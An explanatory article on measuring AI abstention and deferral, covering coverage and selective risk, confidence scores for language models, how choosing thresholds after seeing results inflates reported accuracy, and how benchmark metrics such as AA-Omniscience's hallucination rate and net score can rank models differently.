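# Evaluating AI abstention and deferral without choosing confidence thresholds after the fact

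## What abstention, deferral and confidence thresholds are

An AI system that answers questions or sorts cases can give each answer a confidence score, meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. It then gives only the answers that score above a cutoff, called the confidence threshold. It either leaves the rest unanswered, which is called abstention, or sends them to a person, which is called deferral. Researchers have studied such systems since the 1950s, under the names "reject option" and "selective prediction". Developers now also apply the method to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which produce false answers as fluently as true ones. They usually report how accurate the system is on the items it does answer, and that accuracy depends on the threshold they choose.

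Abstention means that the system gives no answer to an item. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, includes refusals of harmful requests and of questions that nobody could answer. Here the term covers only abstentions caused by low confidence in the answer. Deferral means that the system passes the item to another decision-maker, usually a person. The quality of the answer then depends on that person, so research on deferral usually models the human expert's performance explicitly, as *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) points out.

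### Coverage and selective risk

A selective system has three parts in the account that Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) give in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*: something that produces answers, a confidence score for each answer, and a threshold. The system answers an item if the score is at or above the threshold, and otherwise it abstains or defers. Take a set of *N* items and a threshold *t*. Let *n(t)* be the number of items whose score reaches *t*, and *w(t)* the number of wrong answers among those. Then:

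coverage(*t*) = *n(t)* / *N*

selective risk(*t*) = *w(t)* / *n(t)*

Coverage is the share of all items that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those it answers. Selective accuracy is one minus selective risk. An operating point is a threshold together with the coverage and selective risk it produces.

Both formulas count items in a sample, but users care about how the system will do on new items. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) therefore defines the two quantities as probabilities over everything the system might be given. The counts only estimate those probabilities, and the estimates are poor when few items clear the threshold.

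A small invented example makes the arithmetic concrete. A system answers ten questions, six of them correctly. Sorted by confidence, the answers look like this:

| Confidence score | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

With no threshold at all the system is 60% accurate. Three possible thresholds give three operating points:

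| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 25% | 75% |
| 0.70 | 6 | 1 | 60% | 17% | 83% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 0 | 30% | 0% | 100% |

The rows differ only in the threshold. The system's ten answers and their scores are the same throughout. Raising the threshold can never increase coverage, and it usually lowers selective risk, but not always. At a threshold of 0.85, the system answers four questions and gets one wrong, so its selective risk is 25%, the same as at 0.50 but with half the coverage. The risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold, would show this as a bump. At 0.90 the system makes no errors, but that result is based on only three answers.

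### Ranking and calibration

People ask two different things of a confidence score, and a score can deliver either without the other.

Ranking is how reliably correct answers score higher than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. The six correct and four wrong answers above form 24 pairs, and in 20 of them the correct answer has the higher score, so the AUROC is 0.83.

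Calibration is how closely a confidence score, read as a probability, matches how often the answers are correct. If the scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the answers with a score of 80% are right. Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting answers into bins by score and averaging the gap between score and accuracy across the bins.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) gives the simplest case of a score that is calibrated but does not separate right answers from wrong ones. The system gives every answer a score equal to its own overall accuracy, which is 0.60 in the ten-question example. Calibration is perfect because 60% of the answers are right, but any threshold up to 0.60 keeps every answer and any higher threshold keeps none. A score can just as easily separate right answers from wrong ones without being calibrated.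 If every right answer scores 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98, the scores are absurd as probabilities, but a threshold of 0.99 keeps all six right answers and none of the wrong ones.

To choose which items to answer, a score only needs to rank them, and Geifman and El-Yaniv require nothing more of it. Calibration matters when someone expects the threshold to guarantee a level of accuracy, for instance by setting it at 0.80 and expecting at least 80% of the answers to be right, or when a developer wants to compute the threshold from the harm a wrong answer would do. Calibration also depends on the set of questions. Matta and colleagues show that a score can be well calibrated on a benchmark as a whole and far off on one topic within it. Calibration on someone else's questions is therefore weak evidence of calibration on one's own.

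### Where the scores come from

In an image classifier, the score is often the probability the network assigns to its top class. Language models allow more kinds of score, four of which are common.

There are several ways to estimate a language model's confidence in an answer. The model writes text in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability, so one can combine the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. One can also ask the model to state its confidence, say as a percentage, or put the same question to it many times and take the share of samples that agree with the answer. Another method, called P(True), is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read off the probability of "True" as against "False".

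These methods can give very different results. Matta and colleagues compared three of them using a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters and 1,500 questions from SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Agreement among sixteen samples ranked the answers well, with an AUROC of 0.825. Stated confidence reached only 0.559 and P(True) 0.596, because both clustered at the extremes of the scale, mostly near certainty. When nearly every answer scores close to 1, a threshold can do little to separate them.

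But that order does not hold everywhere. In *Not One Belief* (2026), stated confidence again ranked answers barely better than chance, at 0.564, while P(True) and the likelihood of the answer's tokens both scored about 0.85. After a persuasive second turn in the conversation, the score for stated confidence rose to 0.729 and the score for token likelihood fell to 0.630, reversing their order.

The same method of measuring confidence can give different results on the same answers. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer and its grade fixed and changed only the text that came before the answer when they read the token probabilities. Across five open models and four datasets, the average AUROC of the token score was 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 in both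 cases, so whether it beats token probability depends on the preceding text, which some papers do not report. A claim about what happens when "the model's confidence" is high therefore needs to specify the score and how the tester obtained it.

Stated confidence is the score that ordinary users see, and it tends to be too high. Wei and colleagues found this in every model they tested in 2024, and the problem persists in newer models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested recent models from six laboratories, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the buried-evidence condition, the models gave confidence scores of about 80 or more out of 100 for 120 of their 167 wrong answers.

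### Models that abstain by themselves

Everything so far assumes that someone outside the model can set a threshold anywhere on a confidence score. Many language models instead write "I don't know" without an external threshold, because their training rewarded it. Such a model has one coverage and one selective risk, so it gives a single operating point rather than a risk-coverage curve.

This makes it hard to compare models that answer different shares of questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. We can't tell from these figures which is better at abstaining, because the second model might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Zhang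 and colleagues therefore compare systems at equal coverage.

Instructions in the prompt can sometimes move a model to another operating point. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the prompt told models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated percentage, which the experimenters varied. How well this worked depended on the wording. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Google's Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%, and the experimenters had to search through twenty paraphrases for wordings that worked. Telling models that errors will be penalized is also unreliable. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering as the penalty rose, even where their own stated confidence made abstaining the better choice.

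OpenAI has published a real case with two such models. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, and its grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) sets a newer small model beside an older one. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the last two follow from them:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
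| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Coverage | 48% | 99% |
| Right among answered items | 46% | 24% |

The last row is the number of right answers divided by the number of answers given, which is 22 / (22 + 26), or about 46%, for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24 / (24 + 75), or about 24%, for o4-mini. Out of all questions, o4-mini is more accurate by two points, but out of the questions each model answered, gpt-5-thinking-mini is almost twice as accurate. A press release could truthfully use either comparison. The original SimpleQA results contain the same reversal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of all questions correctly and GPT-4o 38.2%, but among attempted questions Claude was ahead, with 44.5% against about 38%.

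Each metric assigns a value to an abstention, as Zhang and colleagues note. Accuracy over all items counts it as a wrong answer, while the error rate over all items counts it as a right one, so a model can lower its error rate by abstaining at random. Accuracy over answered items excludes abstentions, so it ignores the downside of not answering.

o4-mini has no confidence score, but we can still make a rough equal-coverage comparison. Suppose we added a score and kept only the 48% of responses it ranked highest. If it ranked them perfectly, all 24 percentage points of correct answers would survive, and selective accuracy would be 24 / 48, or 50%. If the score were worthless, selective accuracy would stay near 24%. To match the newer model's 46%, the score would have to keep 22 of those 24 points while discarding about half of o4-mini's answers, which would be hard for any score described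 above. The newer model's abstentions therefore seem useful, although it is still wrong on more than half of the questions it chooses to answer.

A model can also achieve better selective accuracy without abstaining more. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reports that the larger gpt-5-thinking got 55% of the same test right and 40% wrong, which implies that it abstained on about 5% of the questions and was right on 58% of those it answered. Newer models don't always abstain more. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers.

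### Training data, threshold-setting set and test set

Where a score exists, somebody has to pick the threshold, and picking it takes data. Good practice keeps three sets apart.

Developers first fit the model to the training data. They also fit the confidence score at this stage if it needs fitting, for example when it comes from a small classifier that predicts correctness from the model's internal activations. They then choose the threshold on a threshold-setting set of labelled items not used in training. Many papers call this a calibration set or validation set, but the threshold does not have to make the score calibrated in the sense above. Developers use the test set only to measure coverage and selective risk, after every choice is final. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) follows this order, estimating the threshold after training, and coverage and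 risk on a test set.

How to choose the threshold depends on the goal. For a target coverage, *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) uses a percentile of the confidence scores in the threshold-setting set. To answer 80% of items, the threshold goes at the 20th percentile. This requires only the scores. Choosing a threshold for a target error rate also requires knowing which answers were right. Geifman and El-Yaniv did this for a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They split about 10,000 labelled images at random into halves, chose thresholds on one half and measured on the other. With a target of at most 5% errors, selective risk was 4.5% on the half used to set the threshold and 4.9% on the other half, and only the 4.9% measures how the finished system performs.

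The ten-question example had no other half on which to test the threshold. Anyone who sees that the three most confident answers are right and then sets the threshold at 0.90 can truthfully report 100% accuracy on confident answers. But they have used the same ten questions to set the threshold and to test it, and a reader who sees only the 100% can't tell.

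## How choosing a threshold after seeing the results inflates accuracy

The 0.90 in the ten-question example is a post-hoc threshold, chosen after the results were in. Such a threshold tends to make a system look more accurate than it is, even when the person choosing it is honest and does every sum correctly. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The accuracy measured at a threshold is the true accuracy at that threshold plus a chance error, which depends on the questions that happened to be in the test.
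2. Someone who picks the threshold with the best measured accuracy tends to pick one where the chance error was favourable.
3. The accuracy reported for the chosen threshold is therefore too high on average.

### Do the premises hold?

True accuracy means accuracy over all the questions in the population the test represents. If the test is a random sample from that population and the developer fixed the threshold beforehand, the chance error in measured accuracy averages zero, because some tests overstate accuracy and others understate it. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) accounts for this error with a term inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test items. The error is larger when items come in clusters, such as ten questions about one document, than when the same number of items are independent. A test can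 also be easier than the questions users ask, but that error is unrelated to the threshold.

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that the second premise holds for many kinds of decisions. People who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. The EA Forum article *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example, in which three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. The overestimate shrinks when the options' true values are further apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to the paper's figures.

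With a good confidence score, true accuracy is higher at high thresholds than at low ones, so luck has less influence on which threshold has the highest measured accuracy. Reporting that highest measured accuracy still never understates true accuracy on average. Let *t\** be the threshold with the highest true accuracy. The chosen threshold's measured accuracy is at least as high as that of *t\**, and the measured accuracy of *t\** equals its true accuracy on average. The reported accuracy therefore averages at least the true accuracy of *t\**, and no threshold has a higher true accuracy than that.

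Choosing a threshold after seeing the results doesn't inflate accuracy if the choice ignores which answers are right. A developer who uses only the scores to reach a target coverage can't favor a threshold that happens to produce few errors, but one who aims for a target error rate can. In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) chose thresholds on 200 items to answer as many as possible with at most 5% measured errors. On new items, those thresholds exceeded the 5% limit in 49–73% of simulated trials. Medical researchers have measured the same kind of bias in diagnostic cutoffs.

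### An example with a useless score

Suppose a developer would like to write "90% correct when confident" about a system that gets 80% of questions right and whose confidence scores are random numbers. The system's true accuracy is 80% at every threshold, so any higher figure is luck.

If the developer commits in advance to treating the 30 highest-scoring answers as the confident ones, the claim needs at most 3 wrong answers among them. The probability of exactly *e* wrong answers among *n* is

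C(*n*, *e*) × 0.2^*e* × 0.8^(*n* − *e*)

where C(*n*, *e*) is the number of ways to pick *e* items out of *n*. For *n* = 30:

| Wrong answers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | At most 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.1% | 0.9% | 3.4% | 7.9% | 12.3% |

So the false claim succeeds about 12% of the time. Now let the developer look at the top 10, the top 20 and the top 30, and report whichever is best. The claim needs at most 1 wrong answer in 10, or 2 in 20, or 3 in 30. By the same formula, a block of ten answers contains no errors with probability 10.74%, one with 26.84%, two with 30.20% and three with 20.13%. The developer can succeed in three ways:

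- The top 10 contain at most one error. This has probability 10.74% + 26.84% = 37.58%.
- The top 10 fail but the top 20 pass. This requires two errors in the first ten answers and none in the next ten: 30.20% × 10.74% = 3.24%.
- Both fail but the top 30 pass. The first two blocks must contain two errors and one, or three and none, and the last block must contain none: (30.20% × 26.84% + 20.13% × 10.74%) × 10.74% = 1.10%.

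The total is 41.9%, so being free to choose raises the chance of the claim from 12% to 42%.

Most of that rise comes from the smallest group. A developer who had committed to the top 10 in advance would have succeeded 38% of the time, but their figure would be unbiased, because the accuracy of the top 10 averages 80% over many tests. The best of the three figures averages 84.8%. Small samples make the figures noisy, and reporting the highest of several noisy figures overstates accuracy on average. With no minimum group size, the developer could report only the single highest-scoring answer, which is right 80% of the time, and claim 100% accuracy whenever it is right.

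### More answered items, less inflation

The typical size of a chance error is called the standard error. For a true accuracy *p* and *n* answered items it is √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*). At 80% accuracy that is 4 percentage points with 100 answered items and 0.4 points with 10,000. The inflation shrinks at the same rate, as we can see by enlarging the three groups in the example:

| Groups to choose from | Average of the best figure | Chance of a 90% claim |
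|---|---|---|
| Top 10, 20 or 30 | 84.8% | 42% |
| Top 100, 200 or 300 | about 81.5% | 0.6% |
| Top 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 | about 80.5% | practically zero |

Language-model leaderboards show the same pattern in real data, except that people select the top model rather than the top threshold. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, repeatedly split the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half, found the best model on one half and scored it again on the other. The two scores differed by 2.4 points on average. They estimate that top scores on the full benchmarks are 0.09 to 3.86 points too high, with the two largest figures coming from benchmarks with only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks, the estimate is 0.90 points, more than 7 of the 13 increases in that benchmark's top score during 2025. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

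### Nested thresholds and other choices

Thresholds on a single confidence score select nested groups of answers, so the top 30 include the top 20, which include the top 10. A lucky run among the top 10 raises all three accuracy figures, so the developer gets fewer than three separate chances to reach 90%. At least one of the nested groups reaches 90% with probability 42%, compared with 57% if the groups were unrelated sets of the same sizes.

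Allowing every cutoff from 10 to 30 does not raise the 42%. A group of 11 to 19 answers can contain at most one error and still be 90% right, so whenever such a group passes, its top 10 pass too. Likewise, a group of 21 to 29 passes only if its top 20 do. A few hundred possible thresholds are therefore not equivalent to a few hundred independent tries. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, proved a general result of this kind for classifiers: the more often the candidates are right and wrong on the same items, the more of them one can try before the scores become misleading.

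Developers can usually also choose among different confidence scores, prompts, versions of the model and subsets of the questions. These alternatives can overlap much less than nested thresholds do. Suppose the developer in the example had three random scores that picked out different answers, and could use the top 10, 20 or 30 on any of them. The chance of a 90% claim would be 1 − (1 − 0.42)³, or about 80%.

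Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured how much choosing a prompt adds to reported accuracy. They searched for good prompts for eleven open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. When they picked the best prompt and reported its accuracy on the same questions, the figures were on average 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than when they picked it on half the questions and scored it on the other half. Part of that gap arises because half the questions are a poorer guide to the best prompt than the full set, so the inflation itself is probably somewhat smaller. In their simulations, the inflation grew with the number of candidates.

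### Three separate faults

Critics of a selective accuracy figure may have any of three faults in mind, and they need different remedies.

When a developer chooses a threshold and measures accuracy on the same data, the reported accuracy is too high on average. Measuring accuracy on a separate test set fixes this, provided the developer reports the result whatever it is.

Reporting accuracy only at the threshold where it looks best can mislead readers even when the number is correct. Suppose a system's true accuracy is 99% on the 5% of questions it is most confident about, and 70% on the most confident half. A developer who reports only the 99% could mislead a hospital that needs half its questions answered, even after confirming that number on a million new questions. Readers need to see the coverage beside the accuracy, and the results at other thresholds.

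Changing the target once the results are known is harder to spot. A developer might plan to report the error rate at 80% coverage, find it disappointing, and instead report accuracy at 40% coverage or on the topics where the system did well. The developer may have set every threshold on separate data, so that none is post-hoc. But choosing among targets can still favour lucky results, and even on an enormous test set it replaces a target on which the system did badly with one on which it did well. Readers can detect the change only if the developer stated the original target beforehand.

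### Do large test sets make this negligible?

A developer who tests on tens of thousands of items could object that the inflation is too small to matter, and older studies of test-set reuse support this objection.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images that researchers had reused for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures closely, yet accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, more than chance could explain given a margin of error of about one point. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Repeated selection on the old images was an unlikely cause, because the models kept almost the same order and each point gained on an old test set went with more than a point on the new one. If the later models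 had only adapted to the old images, their gains should have shrunk on the new ones.

The same year, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 competitions on the platform Kaggle. Contestants there submit entries repeatedly and see their scores on one part of the test set, while their scores on another part stay hidden until the end. Some competitions drew as many as 35,000 entries, but the visible scores typically overstated performance by less than one percentage point, if at all. Most of the exceptions had very small test sets. One had 90 visible items, and another had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum.

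In theory, the bias can be much larger. According to Mania and colleagues, someone who tries *k* models on *n* items, and uses each result to decide what to try next, can bias the score by as much as √(*k*/*n*), which is 10 percentage points for 100 models and 10,000 items. They attribute the smaller bias seen in practice to similarity between models. Across 66 ImageNet models, two models were on average both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent.

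The objection therefore holds for a developer who picks one threshold on one score, at high coverage, with a large test set. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's experiment, for instance, the gap between the two halves was small enough to have arisen by chance.

Many current tests are far from those conditions. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning contest, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks by 2024, and acknowledged the risk of overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows competitions with wide gaps between visible and hidden scores, but it picks out the widest gaps, so it doesn't show how common wide gaps are.

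People can also choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Some companies tested many versions of a model in private and could publish only the one that did best. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. To see how much luck could affect a score, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

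Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. It estimated that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and said that this benefit fades as new votes arrive. The overlap is a weak defence, because selecting the best score turns ordinary noise into bias. The new votes are a much better defence because they work like a fresh test set, which a fixed benchmark doesn't have. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), companies may still test several versions, but the score of a model tested before release stays marked as preliminary until enough votes have come in afterwards.

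The objection has another weakness specific to selective accuracy. The reassuring studies measured performance over whole test sets, but a claim about confident answers depends only on the items the system answered, and at low error rates mostly on the few it got wrong. If a developer reports a 1% error rate at 10% coverage on a 10,000-item test, the system answered 1,000 items and got ten wrong. Even if the developer fixed the threshold in advance, a 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

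A system with a true error rate of 1.5% will, by chance, make ten or fewer errors in 1,000 answers about 12% of the time. A developer who tries five confidence scores, each with the same true error rate but selecting different answers, can pick the best result and report an error rate of 1% or lower almost half the time.

When the error rate is 1%, getting its standard error down to 0.1 percentage points takes about 10,000 answered questions. A model that answers only 10% of questions would need a test set of 100,000 to reach that number. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, so a 1% error rate on the most confident tenth would be based on about four wrong answers.

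## What counts as an answer, an error and an abstention

A developer can change a model's selective accuracy without moving the threshold, by deciding after the test how to classify the replies. Suppose a model gets 100 questions. It gives 60 right answers and 20 wrong ones, says "I don't know" to 10, and hedges on the last 10 by naming two possible answers. Six of the hedges include the right answer. If the developer treats all hedges as abstentions, selective accuracy is 60 / 80, or 75%. If every hedge counts as a wrong answer, it is 60 / 90, or 67%. If the six hedges that include the right answer count as right and the other four as abstentions, it is 66 / 86, or 77%.

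### Four fractions from the same counts

The choice of denominator matters even when nobody disputes how to grade a reply. A good example is AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe how a second language model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Call the four counts *c*, *p*, *i* and *a*, and their total *N*. At least four figures follow from them:

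| Figure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all items | *c* / *N* | How often does a user get a right answer? |
| Selective accuracy | *c* / (*c* + *i*) | How often is an answer right, if the model gives one? |
| Errors over all items | *i* / *N* | How often does a user get a wrong answer? |
| Hallucination rate | *i* / (*N* − *c*) | When the model does not give a right answer, how often does it give a wrong one? |

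The last row is the benchmark's own definition of "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread as the share of answers that were false. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68.4%, the highest of any model, and a hallucination rate of 70%. The 70% applies only to the 31.6% of questions it did not answer correctly, so it was wrong on about 22% of all questions. The remaining 9% or so were abstentions and any partially correct answers. Of the questions it answered, it got 68.4 / (68.4 + 22.1) right, or about 76%.

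A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model's answers are reliable, either. In the original 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had one of 81%. Haiku got 16% of all questions right and GPT-5 got 39%. These figures imply that Haiku was right on about 42% of the questions it answered and GPT-5 on about 44%, so Haiku's answers were slightly less likely to be right. Its hallucination rate was still much lower because the rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have abstained, and Haiku abstained far more often.

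The rate can also rise when a model improves. A model that gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40, has a hallucination rate of 10 / (10 + 40), or 20%. Suppose its successor has learned the answers to 30 of those 40 questions and is otherwise the same. It still gives 10 wrong answers, but its hallucination rate is 10 / (10 + 10), or 50%.

### The net index

Artificial Analysis ranks models mainly by a net score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index:

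net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / *N*

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* adds a point for a right answer, subtracts a point for a wrong one, and gives zero for an abstention or a partial answer. A model that is right with probability *q* gains 2*q* − 1 points on average by answering, so answering raises its expected score only if *q* is above one half. Fable 5.1 gave 68.4% right answers and 22.1% wrong ones, and the difference of about 46 matches the score on the benchmark's page.

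Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led that page with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Those two numbers are enough to recover the rest. If its accuracy is *A*, its errors are 0.11 × (1 − *A*), and *A* minus those errors is 0.54, so *A* is about 59%:

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all items | 68% | 59% |
| Selective accuracy | 76% | 93% |
| Errors over all items | 22% | 5% |
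| Hallucination rate | 70% | 11% |
| Abstentions and partial answers | 9% | 37% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Fable 5.1 does better on the first row and Gemini 4 Carbon on every other measure of quality. The ranking of OpenAI's two models on SimpleQA also depended on the measure. Gemini 4 Carbon has the higher net score, which counts a wrong answer as doing exactly as much harm as a right one does good. Jackson and colleagues mention a penalty of half a point as a possible revision, under which answering would raise the expected score whenever *q* was above one third. With that penalty, Fable 5.1 would lead, scoring about 57 to Gemini 4 Carbon's roughly 56.

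Jackson and colleagues raised the idea of a half-point penalty because, under the full penalty, a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth out of 36 models in 2025. No real model came close to declining everything. The one that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions, and the leaders now score far above 0. But Artificial Analysis' general ranking of models has the same problem. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience contributes up to 10 of the ranking's 100 points, and one minus the hallucination rate contributes up to 5. A model that declined every question would get 5 points from these two measures, the same as a model that answered every question and got half of them right.

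### A minimum accuracy chosen by someone

A model that never answers has a hallucination rate of zero, so ranking by that rate alone can put a useless model first. On the September 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A sensible fix is to rank only models that also answer a fair share of questions correctly.

Voss (2026) applies such a minimum in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, an article on Auton AI News. The article calls 4.2% the lowest rate among models that get at least 45% of questions right, but it also says the model hallucinates "4.2% of the time". The second description is wrong because the rate is a share of the replies that aren't correct. Those are at most 55% of all replies, so the model gave wrong answers to at most 2.3% of the questions. The article may also name the wrong model,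 because at the start of November Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 4 Argon at 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

Why 45%? Voss doesn't explain the number, and neither the 2025 paper nor the methodology page sets any minimum. Argon's accuracy must have been below about 49%, since with a hallucination rate of 4% anything higher would have put it among the top three on net score. The minimum therefore decides who wins:

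| Minimum accuracy | Model with the lowest hallucination rate | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| 50% | Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 | 70% |

With the 68% minimum in the last row, Fable 5.1 is the only model left, which is absurd but true. This doesn't show that anyone picked 45% to favour Google. Argon led the early November list even with no minimum, so the 45% minimum didn't change which model came first. But a reader who sees only the headline can't tell that, or whether someone set the minimum before looking at the results.

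### Hedged, partial and refused replies

All these fractions depend on how the grader classifies each reply. Before each set of questions, Artificial Analysis told the models that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, but didn't say how much better. The grader then had to decide which replies admitted ignorance. One worked example in the grader's instructions asks who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. The reference answer is Carl Ginet, and the model replies that it doesn't know but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Under the instructions, this counts as not attempted. That is defensible, but the reply still gives the user some true information, and a similar reply naming two wrong philosophers would mislead the user without lowering the model's score.

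The instructions contain no example of the most common kind of hedge, a single answer followed by an expression of doubt, such as "probably 24.8, but I'm not certain". One grader could mark that correct and another not attempted. If a model often hedges this way, its abstention rate depends heavily on the grader.

Partial answers have a similar problem. Under the instructions, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference answer is 28 million, because the reply gives more detail than the question needs. A partial answer adds nothing to the net score, like an abstention. A grader who changes a reply's grade from incorrect to partially correct therefore raises the net score and lowers the hallucination rate, even though the reply is unchanged.

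Artificial Analysis has replaced its grader more than once. In August, it announced that GPT-5.6 Luna would grade AA-Omniscience and two other tests, and it updated its published scores (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Most models moved by less than a point on the company's general index, and the largest change was 2.7 points. AA-Omniscience is a small part of that index, so a model's abstention rate could have shifted by more than its index score did.

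In October the company also halved the question set to 3,000, in part by removing questions that most models had come to answer correctly. It applied the change to every model, gave the benchmark a new version number and warned that old and new scores are not comparable. These safeguards matter because a dishonest tester could also drop questions after seeing the results. They are missing when a developer quietly drops "ambiguous" questions from one model's results.

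A model may refuse a chemistry question because its rules forbid the topic, even if it knows the answer. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) proposes separating such refusals from abstentions caused by low confidence, and scoring the refusals on safety tests. The AA-Omniscience instructions classify both as "not attempted", along with empty replies. This probably matters little on a test of ordinary facts, but on medical or security questions a cautious policy could make a model look very good at recognizing what it doesn't know. Ravikumar also proposes that benchmarks report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions as three separate numbers, which would let readers calculate whichever fraction they need.

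### Questions that have no answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer, so each abstention is a missed chance to be right. Abstaining is the correct reply to questions that have no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets of such questions. They include questions that have no known answer, leave out necessary information, contain a false premise, ask for an opinion, or require more recent information than the model has.

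The usual formulas can be misleading when a test mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. Suppose a model answers all 80 answerable questions, gets 60 right, and correctly declines all 20 unanswerable ones. Its accuracy over all items is 60% if abstentions never earn credit and 80% if correct ones do. Its selective accuracy is 75% either way, because that measure excludes the questions it declined. Scoring only the unanswerable questions doesn't work either, because a model that declines everything would get 100%. Testers need to measure both how often the model declines unanswerable questions and how often it declines answerable ones.

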